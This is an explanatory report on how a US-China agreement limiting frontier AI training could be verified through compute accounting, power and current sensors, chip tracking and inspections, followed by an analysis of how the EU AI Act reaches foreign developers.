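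During the run, the data centre keeps records that it cannot change later without being detected. The developer saves the weights at intervals and hands over a commitment to each snapshot. The chips can add an attestation, a signed report of the software they are running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record that doesn't depend on trusting the chips. A separate device timestamps all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and reduces it to short strings. The developer must later show that its declared work matches this traffic.

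Inspectors can then check whether the declared training happened. They choose snapshots at random, repeat the stretch of training that follows each one with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 stretches and falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. Repeating 60 stretches takes 0.6% of the original computation, or some 17,000 chip-days. The inspectors would do this work in a neutral data centre that both countries have examined and that lets neither see the other's files. No such data centre exists yet. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial repeat.

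Even a perfect repeat shows only that the declared run took place, so inspectors must also rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. This is Scher and Thiergart's next goal, and they call the main method compute accounting. A site with 30,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-days available over 120 days. If the declared run used 2.9 million and serving customers used 500,000, then 200,000 are left, enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is below the limit of 10^25, so the site could not have hidden a prohibited run in that period, although two such sites together could have. Under a limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time.

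The accounts also depend on what share of their maximum speed the chips reached. If the developer reports 35% for the declared run when the true figure was 40%, it can hide an eighth of the work, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, which alone exceeds the limit. Power meters would help inspectors catch the lie, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to estimate the best speed a given workload can reach and how much power it should draw.

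After training, the developer tests the model, and Scher and Thiergart's remaining goal is to assure the Chinese side that the results are authentic. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the verification-tool builder Amodo, gives a good example of a claim that inspectors could check, which is that the model running on certain chips is the same one that passed certain tests. A commitment to the weights can establish this. The neutral data centre could also run secret tests from the Chinese side, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for them. But confirming which model was tested doesn't show that the tests were good, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

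If power meters show more activity than the declared work explains, the developer may only have repeated some training after a crash. Inspectors would ask for the records first, then interview staff, and finally visit at short notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for such visits. The convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so the convention shows how a treaty could be worded but gives little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react.

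The response would have to come before the end of the run. Someone could cut the site's power. In a more automatic design, the chips need a regularly renewed licence and slow to 1% of normal speed when it expires. Whoever controlled the licences could also disable another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware. That protects against abuse, but the accused state's allies could use it to delay the decision beyond day 96.

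### Six layers and their maturity

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. The table gives Ansari's ratings for the hardware and Baker and colleagues' own assessment of the rest.

| Layer | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and weights the chips used | Basic features are on sale; versions fit for a treaty need research |
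| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial repeats of training | Whether the run was genuine and the computation adds up | Coarse power monitoring works now; proof of training needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and hidden sites | Could start now; effectiveness unclear |
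| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Could start now; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use already; difficult for others to check |

Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, and together the layers would miss far fewer violations if they failed independently. Three independent layers that each miss 30% of violations would together miss less than 3%. But a government that controls the site, the staff and the electricity supply can try to defeat all the layers at once, so the real share of missed violations would be higher.

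*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published together in November, sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and describes them as complementary. These labels roughly fit the example. Oversight would cover visits, interviews and whistleblowers, which can show what people at a site saw and did. Governments could begin this soon. Proof would cover the commitments and repeated stretches of training, which can show that a particular claim about a particular computation is true. Commitments are mature technology, but proofs of a whole training run are not. Infrastructure would cover secure chips, taps and neutral data centres, which can show that little happens unrecorded but would take longest to build. The paper also emphasises research that both sides can trust, because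 a device that one side designed in secret would reassure nobody else.

Some Chinese writing is more confident about proof. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, states that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for many small computations, but Ansari reports that such proofs are too inefficient for a large training run, so designers instead rely on repeating samples of the run in a neutral data centre.

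### Whether the hardware will be ready in time

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project, because the members would run the project together.

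Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chips and proofs of training, are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take four years to become widespread. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments have the leverage to demand such features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode between about 2032 and 2036.

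The two forecasts differ partly because they emphasise different equipment. Harack and colleagues see serious obstacles to putting new mechanisms inside chips. A rival government can't check a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it, so China would have little reason to trust a meter in an American design. They prefer to attach separate devices to existing chips. Manufacturers could make these devices with older technology that both sides can inspect. They think several months of focused effort might be enough to deploy them. Scher and Thiergart allow just under two years merely to design and test one version. The longer estimate is more believable because foreign intelligence services would attack these devices, and nobody has yet tested them against such attacks.

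Nvidia's H100 chip already offers confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner, mainly so that cloud customers can share hardware safely. It does not protect a run across several H100s, let alone 30,000, though Nvidia has said it would add this in a later generation. It also offers little protection against an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

Ansari therefore distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid a licence fee would mostly attack the software, and current techniques can stop much of that. A well-funded criminal group could also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. A state could open chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very hard, so it would do better to plant a weakness at the factory. Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to survive every attack if tampering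 leaves traces that inspectors can find later. This is a reasonable standard for chips that stay under inspection.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method, limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the updates exchanged in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The method becomes less effective as researchers keep reducing the communication that training needs, and Ansari cites work that cut it a hundredfold.

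A government that regulates only its own developers can make its rules work before most of the hardware needed to verify a treaty exists. It can use cloud companies' billing records and require the companies to identify large customers and cut off those that break the rules. Ansari rates the records and the cut-offs as usable today and the identity checks as close to ready. These tools miss companies that own their chips, and customers can move to a cloud provider abroad.

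### Sites that nobody has declared

All the equipment in the example sits at a site the developer has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly excludes undeclared compute, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. A country could pass every check at its declared sites and train a prohibited model elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls, this search will fail before the other parts of a regime do. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are still mostly detectable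 if nobody deliberately conceals them, but that detection quickly becomes much harder below this size. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the efficiency trend described earlier, the 30,000-chip run would need only 10,000 chips after a year, which would bring it down to the size below which even unconcealed sites become much harder to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead estimate how many chips a search of the records would miss. They use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Nothing suggests that these chips are in one place or that anyone is hiding them, but 3% of them would be enough for the 96-day run.

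Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. If inspectors record every new chip and see it installed at a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. The longer governments wait, the more chips inspectors will have to find in that first search.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague (2026) examines whether a state could hide the training of frontier models on the seabed, and notes that it remains unclear whether underwater sites on this scale are feasible. Ordinary buildings seem the more pressing problem because there are so many of them.

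### The most demanding design

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement designed to close all these gaps. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

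The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Three comparable proposals set their absolute limits at 10^25 or 10^27, ten or a thousand times higher. The draft's limit is below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

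Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speeds used above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so one such cluster is unlikely to break the main limit, but five working together could do it in a year. A single unmonitored cluster would also pass 10^22 operations, the point at which a run needs approval, in 18 days.

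The draft would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, until inspectors had to worry about home computers. But chip monitoring can't enforce the ban. Scher reports that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. A researcher could do such work with half the number of chips the draft permits.

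Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including inspectors stationed inside AI companies, automated review of code, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The number of people will matter less as AI systems take over the research, since anyone with a capable system's weights can run copies of it.

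Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They add that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, although they think a private race to superintelligence carries the greater risk of tyranny. They also acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants such an agreement, and propose to build up to it in stages.

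They also concede that the chips would still exist, which makes breakout (a dash for a prohibited capability before others can respond) easier. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but would also end most of the permitted uses of AI that the draft is meant to protect.

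The draft's case for including every country is that one country could achieve little alone. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart, at the same institute, wrote that American law might be enough for a time if export controls kept the best chips from rivals and strong security kept rivals from stealing the weights. The United States could then govern frontier development by regulating its own companies. Both conditions depend on a large and lasting American lead, and six months is less time than the designers expect to need for most of the verification equipment.

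## Measurements: what verification methods have detected in tests

Much of the equipment in these designs doesn't exist yet, but in 2026 researchers tested one of its simplest parts, the electrical sensor, on real AI chips. An inspector can clamp their own sensor around a supply cable. A chip can't compute without drawing current, and the readings don't pass through the chips or their software, which the operator controls.

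### How much computation a power reading can rule out

In the example of the 96-day training run, inspectors used power meters to check whether the chips had done more work than the developer declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that such a reading could fail to rule out, even with a perfect meter. They call this limit β and express it as a share of the chip's declared capacity, which is what the chip could do in the same period at full speed, using the number format the operator declared. If β is 0.1, the chip could have done secret work equal to a tenth of that capacity without using more energy than the declared work might have needed.

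The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and different calculations switch different numbers of them. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes much more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors than multiplying by a long, irregular number. The energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which depends on the chip's clock speed.

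On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, the researchers measured energy use of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The size of the numbers accounted for a factor of 13.5 of this variation, and their values for a factor of about 1.9.

Suppose the inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation then cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the chip's idle power is uncertain by about 41 watts. If the declared work took up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work cannot exceed either of these limits:

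- the energy limit, 2.14h + 0.26
- the time limit, 2(1 − h)

The energy limit is the energy that the inspectors can't account for, divided by 0.51 picojoules, the least energy the researchers assume a hidden operation could use. The 2.14 comes from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, and the 0.26 from uncertainty about idle power. The time limit is how much work the chip could do in its remaining time. It contains a 2 because the chip can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which is also why β can be greater than 1. The worst case is when h is 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

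The figure of 1.16 assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to a cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers also ran pairs of tests that used equal energy but did different amounts of work. The largest difference they achieved was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power reading alone is a weak check on the amount of computation.

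Inspectors who know more can lower β. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspectors know or assume | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it themselves | 0.34 |
| That hidden work would cost at least as much as a tested piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was already warmed up | 0.059 |

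β falls to 0.34 only if the inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing that speed is ready for use. If the inspectors don't know it, repeating the declared work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the inspectors' chips need nearly the same energy as the operator's for the same work. The energy use of three more A100s was within 2–3% of the first's, but a comparison across different makes of chip could leave β at about 0.54.

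A β of 0.059 may still be too high for a treaty. The site with 30,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 120 days at full speed. If the same β applied there, the power readings could not rule out 1.8 × 10^25 hidden operations, nearly twice the limit of 10^25. Nobody has shown that it would. The researchers tested one model of chip, read its energy use from its internal counter, and assumed the effect of voltage instead of measuring it. An external meter would also measure the power used for cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

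### What kind of computation a current reading reveals

Sensors were much better at identifying what kind of work a chip was doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200, a newer data-centre chip, for 23.4 hours. The chip trained a small, 168-million-parameter language model, used it to answer prompts, ran other programs or sat idle. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and idling.

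Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of electrical current from declared work, so inspectors don't have to guess in advance how somebody might disguise training. The detector divides the current into five-second windows, describes each by 25 features such as the strength of different frequencies, and flags windows that look unlike the declared work. It raises an alarm when it flags three of five successive windows.

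The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The evidence on disguises is limited because the 99.9% figure comes from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method, and all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise.

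The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and generated replies for less than half an hour, so the data can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,400 false alarms an hour at a site with 30,000 chips, each with its own probe.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. This is the right response if an agreement requires operators to declare everything, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chip was running.

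### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method needs two sets of recordings of permitted work. One trains the detector to recognize this work, and the other sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the windows in that second set exceed it. Mistakes in these recordings can spoil the check without anyone noticing.

In one test, Kimpson left the idle chip out of the first set but kept it in the second. The detector then scored idling as highly unusual, and the threshold rose so high that neither idling nor training set off the alarm. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its output looked the same as that of a working monitor on an honest operator's chip. When both sets lacked the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which made the monitor useless too, but its failure was obvious.

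Inspectors can expose some silent faults by running a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of such a run, while the one with a silent fault flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training. When a little training had contaminated the recordings used to set its threshold, the monitor flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training but missed one disguised run completely. Inspectors therefore need a test run that resembles the hidden work they are worried about.

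Kimpson likens the reference recordings to the template in warhead verification, where inspectors compare a warhead with an object they must first know to be genuine. Inspectors would have to be present for the recordings, and one visit would not be enough. In a smaller test, a reference made on a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work from other days.

### Detectors that learn from examples of training

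Earlier studies gave their detectors examples of both training and permitted work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one H200 GPU as it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its examples.

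The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%. However, they designed that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how well the detector would work on disguises that nobody has tried yet.

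Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's built-in counters instead of an external probe to detect training. These counters report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. A detector built from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked well on a type of chip it had no examples of, as long as it had examples from the other eight.

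For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. In the last round, they designed the disguises knowing how the detector worked, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to 43–87%. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught every case of it. This is encouraging if inspectors can learn about new disguises quickly, but a state would have no reason to reveal its own.

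Training on several chips was harder to hide. On machines with up to eight chips, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns. However, the whole method assumes that the operator can't falsify the counters, and guaranteeing that would require secure hardware that doesn't exist yet.

High accuracy on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on the new recordings, which also came from an H200. One version misclassified all of the prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time but missed one disguised run entirely. Part of the problem may be that the two studies sampled and filtered the current differently. Inspectors would therefore probably have to use the same equipment at every site.

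### Why the power and current results do not conflict

The β study used only the total energy over a period, while the detectors used changes from moment to moment. This difference explains why a power reading can miss so much hidden computation while a current probe catches nearly all hidden training. Similarly, a monthly electricity bill doesn't show how many meals a family cooked, but a minute-by-minute record may well show when the oven was on.

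The results also meet different standards of proof. β is an upper limit on what any operator could hide, given the measured range of energy use, whether or not anyone knows how to hide that much. The 99.9% is the detector's success rate against five disguises, none adapted to beat it, so a better disguise could lower that rate without changing β.

If an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 operations but allows smaller ones, proof that a site was training doesn't show that it broke the rule. Inspectors would also need to know how large the run was. The sensors are therefore better suited to a simpler rule, such as one that lets certain data centres serve finished models but not train new ones.

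### Network traffic and what inspectors might learn

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a design and estimates for a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Researchers have not yet tested the device. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. According to the paper, existing network equipment handles similar tasks at full speed, so this gap is probably an engineering problem.

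Once the device has recorded the traffic, the inspectors would need to check only a sample. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time. A larger concern in the paper is that some hidden data could still leak out in a model's ordinary output. The paper estimates that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips, about 40 million bits a second could leak, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

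An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can also check that they receive only the short strings calculated from the traffic.

The privacy risk of power and current readings is harder to judge. Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because the counters give no access to a model's weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. None of the detection studies measured what else an inspector could learn from the readings that reveal training. Daley's warning that a rival could store such data and analyse it later with better models therefore remains untested.

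There is some evidence that inspectors could manage with less data. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer samples. Coarser readings should reveal less about a model's design, though someone would have to test this by trying to extract secrets from them. A sensor that passed this test would let inspectors check chips without learning design secrets, as the INF Treaty's sensor did with missiles.

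### From one chip to a state's data centre

Tests on a single chip can't show what a meter at a data centre would record. During large-scale training, many chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and their power use drops by around 30% during each exchange. A chip training alone has no such exchange, and on one A100 the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. In this respect, a whole data centre should be easier to monitor than one chip.

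Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated power readings. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without training. The method needed only two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

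Researchers then tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples, but after a full day the detection method had caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest. In a test with a very small model, this disguise also required 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a 96-day run would take about 185 days on the same chips. A company might find this delay ruinous, but a government that expected a military advantage might accept it.

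The test is a reasonable first step, but it used a simulated data centre. The simulation's model of training is based on published measurements, while the researchers designed its model of inference themselves. Real data centres also have equipment that smooths their power use to protect the grid, so the meter might have to be closer to the chips. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of documents, uses power in a similar rhythm to training.

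No experiment has included an opponent with a state's resources. The sensors or counters remained intact in all of them, and detection was weakest when the disguise was unfamiliar or its designers knew how the detector worked. A treaty would probably have to describe the detection method in detail, and a state could spend years developing disguises against it. The evidence is good that sensors can recognise ordinary training on one chip, and promising that they can recognise it in a data centre whose operator makes a moderate effort to hide it. But the evidence is much too weak for Washington or Beijing to conclude that the other's data centres contain no prohibited training run.

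A government that regulates its own developers has an easier task. Its inspectors can supervise the reference recordings, return as often as they like and punish anyone who tampers with a meter. They can also use the electricity grid to look for undeclared sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used meter data from the Caltech campus in California to estimate how visible 16 H100 chips would be. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. By comparing meters at different levels of the network, Parshall found that switching on such a load would produce a signal five to seven times the usual background variation. This method requires trustworthy grid data, which inspectors can usually get at home but not in a rival's territory.

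The most useful next experiment would put an external meter on many chips training a model together. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but do not yet have the equipment.

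## The European Union in practice: regulating through market access

Most frontier developers are foreign, so the EU's influence over them depends mainly on their wish to sell to its about 450 million residents. In other industries, access to this market has been enough to change what companies do worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect in a 2012 article. EU rules spread beyond the EU because firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere.

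The iPhone illustrates both the effect and its limits. After the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple switched to that port worldwide in 2023. But when a different EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it changed the software only for users in the EU. A separate software setting for Europe cost Apple much less than a separate phone would have.

Bradford's theory has five conditions:

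- The market is so large that companies don't want to lose it.
- The regulator has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The regulator chooses stricter rules than other large markets do.
- The thing it regulates can't easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while money can go to a country with lighter rules.
- Companies can't cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

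The EU's market is large and rich, and a company like OpenAI can't move its European customers to another jurisdiction. But it can train a model in almost any country with enough chips and electricity, so EU law has much more power over sales than over research. It is more doubtful that the other conditions hold.

### What the AI Act requires of foreign developers

A foreign developer's duties under the AI Act depend on whether it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this broadly to include downloads, cloud services, models built into applications, and access through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A foreign provider must normally appoint an EU representative before placing a model on the EU market.

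Every provider must document how it made its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The duties that matter most for frontier AI apply mainly to models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a capable model that took less computation, such as DeepSeek-R1, as a systemic-risk model.

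Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The law sets no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. Under the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign, a developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The Commission can challenge that judgement.

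The EU AI Act's military exemption covers AI systems only to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same product to banks and to an army must still comply with the Act when selling to banks. But the Act does not cover systems that a foreign army builds for itself, which are the ones rival governments fear most.

### A model that never leaves the laboratory

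Suppose a company outside Europe trains a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, and uses it only internally to design better models. Internal use is common; OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines whether the law covers models used only internally. That depends on what the company does in Europe.

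| What the company does | Whether the AI Act applies |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model, its users and its results outside the EU, and sells nothing there | No |
| Lets engineers in its Dublin office use the model | Arguably, because the company has put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU |
| Runs the model abroad and sends its research results to Dublin | Arguably, because staff in the EU use the system's output |
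| Uses the model abroad to build a successor, and sells the successor in Europe | Yes for the successor, unclear for the first model |

In the last case, the Commission could try to treat the first model as on the market too. Its FAQ counts a model as on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If the internal model did most of the work of designing the successor, it could well be essential. But it is less clear that a tool used to develop a product is part of "providing" it.

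The EU AI Act's preamble leaves unclear whether the law covers models with systemic risk that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes if these processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under the same recital, however, the obligations start when a model is placed on the market, so a company could argue that "always" means only from then on. A court can use a preamble to interpret a law, but not to override its articles.

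Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are also exempt. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, partly by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific work in small amounts under controlled conditions from product development. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that speeds up work on the next product would not. This reading is sensible, but a company's lawyers would surely cite EU data protection law, where scientific research is a much broader category that includes privately funded technological development.

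The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) can't resolve these disputes, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Even after a favourable ruling, the Commission would still have to find out that an internal model exists. No interpretation would bring the laboratory in the first row under the law, because it has no connection to Europe. The EU is also pushing for a global pact, which could cover such a laboratory if its government joined.

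### Whether a developer can split its product

A developer has a reason to follow a European rule everywhere if a separate European version would cost more than it saves. Suppose a safeguard costs €50 million a year worldwide, or €20 million if it applies only in Europe. If maintaining a separate version costs another €40 million, a single version is cheaper. If it costs €10 million, the developer will split the product. (The numbers are invented.)

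Some of the AI Act's duties, like the charging port rule, have effects outside Europe. Customers in Paris and Denver usually use the same model weights, so a test for dangerous abilities covers both. A developer could train a different model for Europe, but would have to test that one too. Security is even harder to limit to Europe, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will take it from the worst-protected data centre. Once a developer has published a summary of its training data, anyone in the world can read the summary.

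As with the app store, a developer can meet other duties in Europe alone. It can add filters, labels or age checks only for European accounts, switch off a feature there while selling it elsewhere, and send incident reports only to Brussels. It can also release a model in the United States first and in Europe after finishing the tests. The tests might still lead to a safer model for everyone, but only after the rest of the world has used the riskier one for some months.

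The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, the most important duties for catastrophic risk, and weakest for the timing of a release and limits on how people use a model. This prediction is based on costs, and the law has not been enforceable long enough to test it properly.

### Whether a developer can leave

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million.

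Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps a quarter of that as profit. It makes €1 billion a year in Europe, and the largest possible fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is €600 million, so it will probably comply rather than leave. If only 5% of its turnover comes from Europe, it makes €250 million a year there, and one maximum fine would exceed two years of that profit. A fine based on worldwide turnover therefore pushes companies with many European customers to comply, but it may persuade those with few to stay away. A Chinese developer that gives its model weights away and has no assets in Europe has even less reason to comply, because the Commission would struggle to collect the fine.

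So far, developers have more often delayed products or withheld parts of them than left Europe altogether. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most of the world, once it had answered questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta refused to license its image-processing Llama models to European developers, citing regulatory uncertainty. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

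The obstacles in these cases were mainly privacy law and the EU's law on digital markets, so the cases are weak evidence about the AI Act itself. But they show that developers can treat Europe separately when they want to. They also suggest that the European market is hard to give up, since Google and Apple both launched there in the end.

Europe also loses something when a company stays out of its market. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, insisted in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that models with strong cyber abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. These aims can conflict. If a new model finds thousands of security flaws, banning it in Europe would stop European banks and hospitals from using it to find their own flaws, while attackers elsewhere could still use it. Developers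 know this, so a threat to block the best models is less credible than a threat to fine their makers.

### The Code, the staff and the first requests

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. A company that signs can use it to show it complies with the law, while one that doesn't must convince the Commission that its own measures are adequate. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The law still applies to companies that did not sign if they sell in Europe.

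The signatures are only modest evidence of the EU's influence, because several of these companies already had policies to test their models for dangerous abilities. However, some of these policies let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors do, which a legal duty does not allow. The EU may therefore have its greatest effect later, if competition makes developers want to test less.

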